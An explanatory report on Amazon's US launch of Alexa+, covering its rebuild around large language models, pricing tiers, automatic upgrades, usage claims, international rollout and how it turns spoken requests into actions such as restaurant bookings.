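# Amazon's Alexa+ launch in the United States and its competition with Gemini, ChatGPT and Siri

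## What is a voice assistant, and why did Amazon rebuild Alexa?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. It may run on a phone, in a car or on a smart speaker, a home device that listens for a wake word and then passes on what the user says next. A smart display is a smart speaker with a screen. Amazon launched its assistant, Alexa, in 2014 with the Echo speaker. On 4 February 2026 the company opened a successor, Alexa+, to everyone in the United States. Alexa+ takes the same household requests and many new ones, but Amazon rebuilt it around large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

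Alexa+ competes with assistants from Google, OpenAI and Apple. Google Assistant reached home speakers in 2016, and Google is replacing it there with Gemini for Home, which also uses a large language model. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its spoken mode, ChatGPT Voice, but has no speaker of its own. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and shipped a rebuilt version, Siri AI, as a beta in September 2026.

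### How the original Alexa handled a request

When someone says, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes," the speaker detects the wake word, "Alexa", and sends the sound that follows to Amazon's servers, where speech recognition software turns it into text. Another program matches the text to one of a fixed list of intents, which are named actions that programmers have defined in advance. Here the match might be an intent named SetTimer. That intent has a blank for the duration, called a slot, which the program fills with "ten minutes". It then sends the structured command, SetTimer with a duration of ten minutes, to the code that runs timers. That code starts the timer and returns a line of text, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

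In *Just ASK* (2017), the Amazon engineers Kumar, Tucker and colleagues described the toolkit that let outside developers add abilities to Alexa. These abilities are called skills, and are roughly what apps are to a phone. The engineers compared an intent to a function in a computer program and its slots to the function's parameters. To build a horoscope skill, for example, a developer writes an intent for fetching a horoscope, slots for the star sign and the date, and a few sample sentences with gaps for both. Alexa recognizes the user's speech and matches it to the intent and slots, then sends the structured request to the developer's web service and reads out the response.

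The system compiles the developer's sample sentences into patterns, so a request that matches one exactly always reaches the right intent. A statistical model handles wordings that are not on the developer's list. Amazon also isolated each skill so that a bad one could not harm the rest of Alexa. As a result, users had to enable a skill before using it, and they could not reach Alexa's ordinary functions while it was open. Even so, developers had built more than 25,000 skills by November 2017.

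This design could not handle a request like "I can't see, turn it all on," an example that a former research intern on the Alexa team gave to Goldman (2024) in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*. The sentence names no room or device, its first half is a complaint, and no slot has "it all" among its values. A programmer could add that exact sentence to the samples, but other people will phrase the request differently, for example by saying that it's pitch black in here.

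### What a language model changes

A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes whole answers by repeating that prediction. It has learned so many ways of phrasing things that developers don't need to give it a list of sample sentences. It can also operate other software. Developers describe the available tools to the model, the model writes the name of a tool and the settings to use, and ordinary code carries out the call. Programs make such calls through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another.

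An LLM that can control a set of lamps can interpret "I can't see, turn it all on" as a request for light. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a help page, tells customers that they can say "It's dark in this room" and don't need to memorise device names. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes a user upstairs who mentions being about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove, and the assistant turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. LLMs can also handle longer instructions. When Amazon first previewed an LLM-based Alexa in September 2023, it gave the example of a parent dictating a weeknight routine in one sentence, with a bedtime announcement at nine, dimmed lights upstairs, the porch light on and a bedroom fan running.

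None of this makes an LLM reliable at controlling a lamp. Loose wording is fine in conversation, but an API call has to name a lamp that exists and a brightness it accepts. In a technical post in February 2025, Amazon acknowledged that LLMs do not inherently support APIs, often give different answers to the same question, and sometimes hallucinate, or make things up. The company wrote that this may be acceptable in a chat window, but not when controlling devices at home.

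In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) described a home with four devices to three small language models and gave them ordinary requests. When told to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, the largest model issued a command to it anyway, and the other two adjusted the living-room thermostat. When told to "turn off the light" in a home with two lights, all three chose the living room without asking. For "good night, secure the front door", the largest model wrote a command to unlock the door and then one to lock it. These were small models of an older generation, the sort that can run inside a house, and bigger ones do better. To prevent such errors, the researchers' system makes the model choose a room, then a device, then an operation, each from a list of what the home contains, and refuse if its confidence is too low. In this respect it resembles the original Alexa,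 which often failed to understand people but could only pick an intent that a programmer had written.

Larger models still struggle with requests that involve time or conditions. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. On single commands, the best scores were 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both since superseded. On standing rules, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects motion, the best score was 70.7%. Accuracy also fell as the homes grew from flats with a few devices to a house with 135. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 LLM-based agents, which handled explicit device commands reliably but did worst at scheduling. To turn off the lights and the humidifier in ten minutes, for example, a model must work out the clock time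 and schedule the commands for then. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, was much better at scheduling but took three to five times as long, which is too slow for someone waiting for a device to respond.

Both benchmarks test models without the safeguards a company would build around a product, so they measure how hard Amazon's problem is rather than how well Alexa+ works. At 95% accuracy, a household that gives twenty simple commands a day would still see about one fail daily. People tolerate odd answers from a chatbot more readily than failed commands, such as a light that doesn't turn off when asked.

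### From the Echo to ChatGPT

The idea for Alexa came from the talking computer in *Star Trek*, a favourite of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon built the software on technology from Evi, a British start-up it acquired in 2012, which answered questions by searching a defined set of facts. According to Goldman, the finished product was a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. Amazon had shipped more than 20 million Alexa devices by 2017 and passed half a billion in 2023.

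Most owners used Alexa's voice functions only to play music, set timers and turn on lights, according to Tech Monitor's summary of internal Amazon documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2021. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* reported further figures from the same documents. A quarter of American households had an Alexa device, but in some years 15% of new users had stopped talking to theirs within a week. Within three hours, new owners had found half of the features they would ever use. Amazon replied that this last figure dated from 2016 and no longer held, that usage was growing and that tens of millions of people used Alexa every day. Both accounts can be true, because people can use Alexa as a kitchen timer every day for years without wanting it to do more. That was awkward for Amazon, which was losing money on the hardware and hoped that Alexa would lead customers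 to its other services.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, made Alexa look old almost at once because it was free and could hold a conversation, while Alexa still relied on commands. Alexa staff began testing ChatGPT within hours. According to a Wall Street Journal finding repeated in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024), they found that the code it wrote for controlling some Alexa features was sometimes better than the output of Amazon's internal systems. One senior data scientist told Goldman they had warned directors about generative AI in mid-2022, without effect. After ChatGPT's release, executives spent the Christmas period pressing their teams for something to offer customers.

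### The rebuild and its delays

Amazon demonstrated a new version of Alexa on 20 September 2023. David Limp, then head of devices, said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Echo in front of reporters and talked with it about college football. Amazon had built a language model specifically for voice, and it promised American customers a free preview "soon". It tested the feature on small groups but never released the preview to the general public. Amazon presented a finished product seventeen months after the demonstration.

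Accuracy was one reason. A former employee told Goldman that the new model had failed the company's own criteria for release. In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence and had earlier been Alexa's chief architect, named hallucinations, response speed and reliability as remaining hurdles in The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025). Hallucinations "have to be close to zero", he said. The standard was this strict because Amazon was counting tens of millions of interactions an hour. At even ten million, a 1% error rate means 100,000 mistakes every hour.

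Alexa also had to respond quickly, but checking an answer or using a larger model takes time. In a November 2024 internal memo that Del Rey obtained, employees called the lag between request and response "a critical issue". People who had tried the new Alexa rated it 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. By then, Amazon had missed at least three planned announcement dates in that year alone.

The old Alexa made the rebuild harder because Amazon's customers expected their timers and lights to keep working, whereas OpenAI could start from nothing. One former manager concluded that Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but told Goldman that senior staff wanted to "burn the bridge" and work only on the new one. The Irish Times reported that the software to translate between the two became a big problem itself. In August 2024 Amazon expected to launch with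 just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 on the original Alexa, and staff worried about asking people to pay a subscription for less.

Former employees also blamed problems within Amazon. Alexa's users had spent years speaking in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations for training a model and its staff had to invent them. One scientist said that the model was trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and that the team lacked the newest chips. Separate divisions for music, the home and shopping each tuned the shared model on their own data, so improving it for music could make it worse at controlling lights. Several people said that Amazon gave its cloud business priority over Alexa. An Amazon spokesperson disputed much of this, calling the former scientists' information dated, saying the company had hundreds of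 thousands of AI chips and denying that Alexa had lost priority.

The technical explanations are better supported, because Prasad gave them on the record and the leaked memo is consistent with them. The complaints about rival divisions and neglect come from more than a dozen former employees, most of them anonymous, although their accounts matched. Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025) noted that Apple, the other early entrant, was also struggling to combine an old assistant with generative AI.

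Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*, observed that the company appeared to have given up on relying on one custom-built model. Alexa+ used several, including Amazon's own Nova models and Claude, made by Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. Earlier demonstrations had featured conversation about football, but these showed Alexa+ handling errands, such as booking a restaurant table, ordering a car for a spouse and texting the babysitter. OpenAI and Google had by then released their own voice modes. Amazon planned to give a limited number of customers early access from March. Shortly before the event, the Washington Post had reported that wrong answers to test questions were still delaying the public release.

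## What did Amazon release in February 2026, and on what terms?

On 4 February 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ available to all customers in the United States. It came at no extra cost with Prime, Amazon's paid membership, which also covers fast delivery, video and music. Without Prime, it cost $19.99 a month. The first customers had received Alexa+ on 31 March 2025, when Amazon began early access, which was limited to invited or enrolled people while Amazon was still changing the product.

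### Early access

To join the trial, customers signed up on Amazon's website and waited for an invitation. They also needed an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21, all of them smart displays, according to TechRadar's *Alexa+* (2025). Testers could ask questions, manage calendars, send emails and texts, search photos, play music and control devices at home. The trial was free with or without Prime, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in the US*. Amazon had announced at the unveiling that people without Prime would later pay $20 a month, as Fortune (2025) reported.

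Amazon sent out the invitations in waves. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors in the spring that Alexa+ was available to over 100,000 users. Engadget's *Amazon rolls out Alexa+ to more Early Access users* quoted a spokesperson as saying that "hundreds of thousands" had tried it. A month after Jassy gave his figure, the company confirmed more than a million users, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Available for Over 1 Million Testers in the US* (2025). By the end of the year, anyone who bought one of the latest Echo devices got access automatically, Consumer Reports noted, and Amazon had promised to keep early access open "through at least January 2026". It had also put Alexa+ on a website, Alexa.com, for people without an Echo.

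### The three tiers

Amazon (2026) described three ways to use Alexa+ in its launch announcement. Prime cost $139 a year at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

| | With Prime | Paid, without Prime | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No charge beyond Prime ($139 a year) | $19.99 a month | Free |
| Where it works | Compatible Echo, Fire TV and Fire tablet devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app | The same | Alexa.com and the Alexa app only |
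| Who can use it | The whole household | The whole household | Any customer, with or without Prime |
| Features | Everything, including voice, smart-home control, bookings, shopping and family calendars | The same | Text chat for quick answers, planning and research |
| Usage limit | None | None | Yes, but Amazon did not disclose it |

The paid plan, which Amazon now calls Alexa+ Standard, costs about $240 a year, $100 more than Prime. GeekWire saw the price mainly as a way to show Prime members what they were getting for free.

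Amazon was vague about the limits of the free chat from the start. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* reported that the company would not say how much activity it allowed. Tom's Guide also understood from Amazon that the free version would have all the features of the paid one, but the announcement described a text chat for answering questions and making plans. Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* ruled out free use on Echo speakers, Fire TVs (televisions and streaming sticks that run Amazon's software) and Fire tablets. An Echo owner who paid for neither Prime nor Alexa+ could therefore type to the new assistant on a phone, but their speaker still ran the original Alexa.

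For paying customers and Prime members, Alexa+ worked on most of Amazon's recent hardware. Besides speakers and displays, Tom's Guide listed Echo Buds (earphones), Echo Frames (glasses) and Echo Auto (a device for cars). Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* restricts the service to personal accounts with a supported language and country. A firm with an Echo on its business account has to reset the device to factory settings and register it to a personal account before it can run Alexa+.

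### Upgrading a household, and going back

A Prime member can upgrade by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" or by signing in at Alexa.com. The assistant then asks for the member's name and interests, sets up a profile and offers to learn their voice so it can tell household members apart. It also helps the member invite the rest of the household to make their own profiles.

Couples who keep separate Amazon accounts have to take an extra step to get the coverage Amazon promises for "the whole household," because Alexa+ cannot switch a device from one person's account to another's. In its help pages, Amazon recommends that every adult in an Amazon Family, its arrangement for linking accounts in one home, accept the upgrade individually. When Alexa+ comes with a newly bought device, the access belongs to the account that registered the device.

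In late December 2025, Amazon began emailing some Prime members who had not asked for Alexa+ to say that it would update their Echo devices. The change "won't require any action from you", the company wrote in one version of the email, quoted in Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*. Customers could not refuse in advance and could only switch back afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. In mid-January, Ticong (2026) reported in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* that Reddit users objected to the lack of consent and wanted a proper way to opt out.

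At the public launch a few weeks later, Tom's Guide described upgrading as voluntary, with prompts that customers could accept or ignore. This applied only to people who had not yet been upgraded, because Amazon had already switched others automatically, though they could switch back. PiunikaWeb (2025) took the automatic upgrades as a sign that too few people had opted in. This is plausible but hard to check, because Amazon gave its total of "tens of millions" only after the upgrades had begun, and did not separate people who had asked for Alexa+ from those who had received it automatically.

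Customers can return to the original Alexa with a voice command. The emails told them to say "Alexa, exit Alexa+", and Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gives the command as "End Alexa+". The switch turns on Follow-Up Mode, so the speaker keeps listening for another request after it answers. People who dislike this have to turn it off separately. Other members of a household can leave without ending the main account holder's subscription. Prime members who deactivate Alexa+ on its website lose it at once, while customers on the paid plan keep it until the end of the billing period. Nobody can deactivate the free chat on Alexa.com and in the app. One user claimed to have been "flooded with ads" after returning to the old Alexa, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026), but a single complaint does not establish that Amazon treats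 people who leave differently.

### Which older devices cannot run it

Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* excludes the first two generations of the Echo and Echo Show, the first Echo Dot and Echo Spot, and the Amazon Tap portable speaker. It also excludes the Fire 7 tablet, along with other tablets and Fire TVs that run old versions of Amazon's operating system. Tom's Guide described fewer exclusions at the launch, telling readers that almost everything except first-generation Echo speakers would work with Alexa+.

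It is unclear whether the second-generation Echo supports Alexa+. It is not among the exclusions in BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+*, which also drew on a list from Amazon, or in Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices*, which dates from the unveiling. Other details in the earlier lists also changed. BGR reported that the Echo Studio, Buds and Auto did not yet support Alexa+, but Tom's Guide counted the Buds and Auto as compatible by February 2026. Amazon's help page is probably the best guide for owners of a second-generation Echo.

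Excluded devices keep running the original Alexa, even when the owner's account has Alexa+. A family with an old Echo Dot and a new Echo Show therefore has two different assistants that answer to the same name, and a loosely worded request that works on the Show may fail on the Dot. Amazon had sold over 600 million Alexa devices by the time it unveiled Alexa+, though many of the oldest are probably no longer in use.

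### Amazon's usage figures

Amazon made two claims about usage in its launch announcement. The first was that tens of millions of people had joined early access, but Amazon did not say how many of them talked to Alexa+ in a given week.

The second claim was that customers were interacting with Alexa+ "more than twice as much overall". Amazon did not define an interaction, which matters because a task can take more turns with Alexa+ than with the original Alexa. Setting a timer with the original Alexa takes one request and one reply. A customer who asks Alexa+ to find a restaurant might then ask for something cheaper, change the time and confirm the booking. If each request counts, that is four interactions for one booking. The total could therefore double even if people brought no more tasks to the assistant than before. A count of separate conversations or completed tasks would show whether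 they did, but Amazon gave neither.

Amazon did not state a baseline for the comparison either. It may have compared the same people before and after they upgraded, or early Alexa+ users with everyone on the original Alexa. The second comparison would favor Alexa+, since people who join a waiting list or buy a new smart display are likely to be keener than average. Amazon also did not say what period it measured, which matters because people often use a new gadget more in its first weeks.

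### The correction of 1 September

Alexa+ became free for Prime members in February 2026. On 1 September 2026, Amazon revised the launch announcement and added a note at the top. Its only stated reason was "to better describe the Alexa+ tier details".

Amazon revised the wording of the offer but not its terms. 9to5Toys' *Amazon announces Alexa+ access for everyone in the U.S* had quoted the original in full, with the same three tiers, price and undisclosed limit on the free chat. In the new version, Amazon explicitly opened the free chat to everyone, including Prime members, and relabelled the $19.99 plan as a subscription "without Prime".

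The edit still caused some confusion. The trade publication CX Dive (2026) reported that Amazon had announced on "Tuesday" that Alexa+ was now free for all Prime members. 1 September was a Tuesday, so the reporter had probably taken the revised page for a new announcement. Prime members had already had Alexa+ at no extra cost for seven months.

### Free use on Fire TV

Two weeks earlier, on 19 August, Amazon had changed the terms by making Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, whether or not the owner has Prime. The offer covers current Fire TV sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions, and sets from Hisense and Panasonic with Alexa+ built in. Here too the upgrade is automatic, and Amazon told customers they had nothing to download or activate.

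For the first time since early access ended, people who paid for neither Prime nor the monthly plan could speak to Alexa+ on a Fire TV. They could describe the kind of film they wanted, ask follow-up questions, dim the lights or lock the front door. Amazon reserved some features for Prime members and subscribers, including Routines (sequences of actions that run automatically), searches for particular moments in Ring camera recordings, and more advanced home automation modes. The offer did not extend to Echo speakers in the same house (Mehta, 2026, *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*).

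Amazon reported that customers had nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV as with the original Alexa. This is slightly more precise than the launch claim because it counts conversations, though Amazon did not define those either. Readers of Mehta's article could think that the number of users had doubled, which Amazon did not claim.

### New hardware in October

In the autumn, Amazon released two sets of devices designed around Alexa+. The first, on 8 October, was a line of three Alexa Tablets with 8-, 11- and 12-inch screens, starting at $229. They run Android with the full Google Play Store (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*), so owners can install Google's apps alongside Amazon's. Alexa+ supplies a personalised home screen and takes spoken requests hands-free.

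On 28 October Amazon (2026) announced five products for the home. The new Echo Dot costs $99.99 and contains a Wi-Fi extender and a smart-home hub that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats. Part of its chip runs AI on the device, which helps it filter out background noise and detect when someone is talking to it. A version of the larger Echo Studio speaker with a camera costs $249.99, $30 more than the model without one. A user can hold up a board game and ask for the rules, or show Alexa a cereal box to reorder the cereal. The other three products are a bedside clock without a camera (the Echo Time), a large smart display with Fire TV built in (the Echo Show 16) and a digital photo frame.

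Alongside these products, Amazon reported that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences" and were talking to Alexa two to three times more. It did not say which experiences it had counted. They may include Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store that the company made by combining Alexa+ with an earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people use Alexa+ itself. In an announcement after the American launch, Amazon put the number of Alexa+ users specifically at "tens of millions".

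### Launches abroad

The United States was the first country where Alexa+ left early access, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free to Use on Compatible Fire TV Devices*. Early access began in Canada in the autumn of 2025, and Amazon opened the service to all Canadians on 11 June 2026, according to Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). By August it had also reached Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe. British customers without Prime pay £19.99, according to GB News' *How YOU can unlock Amazon's Alexa+ upgrade*.

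Amazon launched Alexa+ in India and Japan only in early access. *Amazon invites Indian users to beta-test a Hindi version of Alexa+* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 June that the company was looking for Hindi-speaking testers. Amazon opened early access in India in mid-September, according to *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (GadgetBond, 2026).

The Japanese service started on 29 October and is free during early access. It will then cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra with Prime, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Amazon put the new Echo Dot and Echo Time on sale in Japan at the same time. At the launch event, an Amazon manager asked Alexa+ in Japanese what to pack for a mountain hike, had it add a rain jacket to the shopping basket, and told it to book dinner for four.

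## How does Alexa+ turn a spoken request into an action?

Alexa+ turns speech into text, picks a group of tools that suits the request, chooses a command from that group, fills in the details and sends the command to the service that carries it out. Language models make most of these choices. The original Alexa followed a similar path, but it matched requests to intents that programmers had written.

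The engineer Luu Tran and the product lead Sai Rupanagudi, who both worked on rebuilding Alexa, gave the most detailed public account in a talk at Amazon's cloud conference in December 2025. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Amazon's developer documentation from the summer of 2026 adds the exact commands for tasks such as booking a table.

### Models and experts

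More than 70 models support Alexa, according to Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*. They include Amazon's Nova models and, as Anthropic has confirmed, Claude, which Alexa+ reaches through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. Some are smaller models trained for a single job. Tran said using an LLM to handle "Alexa, stop" would be overkill.

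A router, the software that assigns each request to a model, balances accuracy against speed. Amazon could run several models on every request and take the fastest or best answer, but Tran said this uses too much computing power to be the only method. The company combines several techniques, which Tran did not describe.

Amazon has also said little about how it divides the work between Nova and Claude. NBC Miami reported that, around the time of the unveiling, a spokesperson told reporters Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex ones. Early access had not begun, so this was probably test traffic, and the share may have changed since. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Rausch said Amazon starts with its own models but that the system is "model agnostic". The interviewer suspected this was a way to avoid saying which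 model did what.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon would not say which ones, according to Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop — eventually* (2026). Alexa+ may be one of them, but neither company had confirmed this at the time.

After receiving a request, a language model chooses among what Amazon calls experts. TelecomTalk's *Amazon Unveils More Conversational AI Assistant Alexa+, Free for Prime Subscribers* quotes Amazon's definition of these as groups of "systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular tasks. An expert is therefore more like a set of tools with instructions than a separate AI. The reminder expert, for example, holds the commands for creating and changing reminders.

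### Booking a table, step by step

Suppose on Monday 7 December 2026 a customer says to an Echo Dot, "Alexa, book a table for four on Friday and remind me to leave on time." Amazon has documented most of the steps that follow, though not for this exact request. The booking commands come from an interface that Amazon published for restaurant services in July 2026. Older partners such as OpenTable may use different commands.

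The system starts when it detects the word "Alexa". Before the customer says anything more, it looks up the device, the device's time zone and the customer's account. Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. If it mistakes "four" for "five", the result can be a wrong booking even if every later step works correctly. The noise filtering in the latest Echo Dot should make such errors rarer, but Amazon has not said by how much.

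In 2023, Amazon presented a model that produces speech directly from speech, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa unveils new speech recognition, text-to-speech technologies*. But Rupanagudi's talk described speech recognition as a separate step, which suggests that Alexa+ still converts most requests to text.

Next, the model has to identify the two tasks in the sentence and choose an expert for each. Tran called this probably the hardest and most important choice, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong one. His example was a request to let him know if Daisy, a dog, had not been fed by noon, which could belong to the notification, reminder or calendar expert. "Remind me to leave on time" is ambiguous in the same way. If the model picks the calendar expert and adds an event at the time of the dinner, the customer will be late, even though that is a reasonable response to the request.

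For the booking, the model needs a restaurant and a time, which the customer has not given. Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+* explains that Alexa may ask about the type of food, the time and the location before it recommends a few places. A language model could instead guess seven o'clock, since people often eat then. Amazon tries to prevent this with rules that an outside service must meet before Amazon publishes it. Its *Functional Requirements* tells developers to ask for missing details instead of assuming them. On a speaker without a screen, they may offer no more than five options at a time.

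If the customer chooses an Italian restaurant and asks for a table for four around seven on Friday, Alexa+ sends the reservation service a command named GetAvailability. The command contains the restaurant's ID, the party size, and a start and end time. "Friday" is converted to a date, so the start might be 2026-12-11T18:30. The service returns either up to 50 free times or an error from a fixed list, such as the party being too large or the restaurant requiring a credit card. Some errors can include details, such as the largest party the restaurant accepts, that Alexa+ could use to suggest an alternative.

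Before making a booking, Alexa+ checks whether it has permission to share the customer's name, email address and mobile number, and asks for permission if it doesn't. On a speaker without a screen, it must also read back the key details and wait for an explicit "yes". This lets the customer catch a misheard number or a wrong date, but only if they listen, and a household that books often may start saying "yes" out of habit.

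Alexa+ then sends the CreateReservation command. If another diner has taken the table since the first check, the service returns an error and Alexa+ has to offer another time. A lost reply is harder to handle because Alexa+ cannot tell whether the service made the booking, and a second attempt could reserve a second table. For this reason, Amazon marks the command as unsafe to repeat and provides an error for overlapping reservations. Its certification rules also require services to detect duplicates.

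If the booking succeeds, the restaurant service returns a reservation number, Alexa+ announces the booking, and the event appears in the customer's calendar. The service also sends an email, which is worth checking because it comes from the company that holds the reservation rather than from a language model.

The reminder has to come last because it depends on the booking time. Amazon designed Alexa+ to string commands together in this way, giving the example of booking lunch and then texting a friend about it. According to Tran, a reminder command needs a time, a message, a recipient and any conditions. To set the time, Alexa+ would have to estimate the journey from the customer's home and subtract it from the booking time, so a 25-minute drive to a seven o'clock table means a reminder by 6:35. Amazon has not documented this calculation. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from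 DeepLearning.AI, reported that Alexa+ can advise people to leave early when traffic is heavy, which suggests that it has the information it would need. The article disclosed that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

Later changes could cause another problem. If the customer moves dinner to eight, Alexa+ updates the reservation through the restaurant service, but it should also move the reminder, which a different expert handles. The restaurant interface covers only the booking, so the model itself would have to keep track of the connection between the two.

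Errors add up over so many steps. Suppose Alexa+ makes six choices for a booking and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one booking in nine will have at least one error. Asking the user to confirm catches some of these errors before the booking is made.

### Speed against thinking time

People expect a light to come on almost instantly. For longer tasks, Rupanagudi said, Alexa+ has a couple of seconds at most to acknowledge the request. When Tran's team reached the accuracy it wanted, the system was too slow.

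The engineers first tried to reduce the delay with ordinary methods. They ran independent commands at the same time and let the system start before the customer had finished speaking. For example, a request that begins "let me know when" already suggests a reminder. These methods helped, but not enough, because the language model caused most of the delay.

Models write their output one token at a time, and the ones Amazon used took orders of magnitude longer to write a token than to read one. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, can improve accuracy but is therefore slow. Amazon used it to find bugs but turned it off for customers. Turning it off had a downside, since a model that reasoned first did much better at scheduling in Seo and colleagues' tests.

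The largest saving came from running the model fewer times. For example, if setting a reminder takes three commands and the model has to choose each one in turn, combining them into one command lets the model run once instead of three times. Amazon redesigned many of its internal commands this way. It also trained models on the kinds of requests Alexa receives so that the models could work faster.

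Amazon also reduced the amount of text the model has to process for each request. Every request reaches the model inside a prompt, a long text that includes instructions and a list of available tools. Most of this text never changes, so the system can process it once, save the result and reuse it, which is called prompt caching. This is now a standard feature of commercial models, but Amazon had to develop it with its suppliers. The saved result can be reused only up to the first difference between prompts, so engineers put the fixed instructions first and the customer's details at the end. They also replaced long device IDs with short placeholders and restored the real ones afterwards. Because the placeholders are the same for everyone, two customers who say "Alexa, stop" can share one saved result.

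Another method uses two models at once. A small, fast model predicts which command the customer wants, and Alexa+ starts running it while a larger model processes the same request. If both models choose the same command, the customer gets the result sooner. Otherwise, Alexa+ discards the early work and runs the larger model's command. Tran warned that this is safe only for commands that are harmless or that the system can undo. By that standard, Alexa+ could look up available restaurant tables early, but it should not book one until the larger model has finished.

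Outside services can still slow a request down. Amazon advises them to return search results within three seconds, and slower ones must have Alexa say something like "Searching flights — one moment". Some tasks avoid this problem because nobody is waiting for an answer. In TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat*, Rausch described growing interest in a feature that monitors Ticketmaster in the background for high-demand tickets.

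Most of these details date from the December 2025 talk. Models have since become faster and more capable, so Amazon may have changed some of its choices, including the decision to turn off chain of thought.

### Predictable control against free conversation

Alexa should do the same thing every time someone says "Alexa, turn on the lights," but it should vary its response to "Alexa, I'm bored" or it soon becomes tiresome. The original Alexa was predictable in both cases, and a team of comedy writers wrote its jokes. A language model varies its answers by default, which suits casual conversation but is bad for commands that should always have the same result.

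In an example Rupanagudi gave, a model told that the room looks dark might discuss the remark at length and then try to switch on a lamp the household does not own. The small models that Masood and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake. To prevent this, Amazon puts the relevant facts in the prompt, including a list of the customer's devices. For news, Alexa+ draws on the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets, so it does not have to rely on what a model learned in training.

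Giving the model more information did not always help, however. Early on, the engineers showed it examples of requests with the correct command for each, and accuracy improved. They added another example whenever they found a bug, but accuracy eventually fell. Some of the examples contradicted each other, and the model copied others too closely. A list of lamps helped with lighting but made the model worse at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one area caused trouble in another.

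Amazon removed many of the examples and instead gave its commands names and structures clear enough for a model to interpret. Obvious instructions also did harm, because telling a model to use a command named "create reminder" for creating reminders only takes up attention. The order of the prompt mattered too, because models gave more weight to text near the end.

This tuning made Alexa+ more reliable but also, in Tran's word, "robotic". The team then loosened the system a little to bring back some personality. The team also added safety checks on the text going into and out of the models, because it did not trust them to always follow safety instructions.

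The fixed commands for outside services add another safeguard. A restaurant booking needs a whole number of guests and a date in one exact format, so the software rejects a vague answer from the model. It still accepts a wrong answer in the right format, so only the customer can catch a booking made for Thursday instead of Friday.

### Memory and household members

Alexa+ can use what Amazon already knows about a customer, including purchases, music, videos, delivery addresses and payment methods. Customers can also tell it things to remember. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ has stored that one person loves pizza, their daughter is vegetarian and their partner avoids gluten, and it uses these details to suggest a restaurant. It also learns preferences from repeated behaviour and sometimes asks the customer to confirm them.

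Families can also email documents to Alexa+, such as a school timetable, and later ask when an exam is. Tran gave this as an example of a task where an LLM is the wrong tool, because putting the whole document into every prompt would be slow. Alexa+ presumably handles other memories similarly, retrieving only those relevant to the request, but Amazon has not described how it selects them.

The assistant has to identify who is speaking to use the right person's memories. It can use the voice profiles that customers set up, and in 2023 Amazon described combining voice with an Echo's camera and presence detection. Amazon has published much less about how recognition works in Alexa+ or how often it fails. A mistake could add a dinner to the wrong person's calendar or reveal one person's plans to another.

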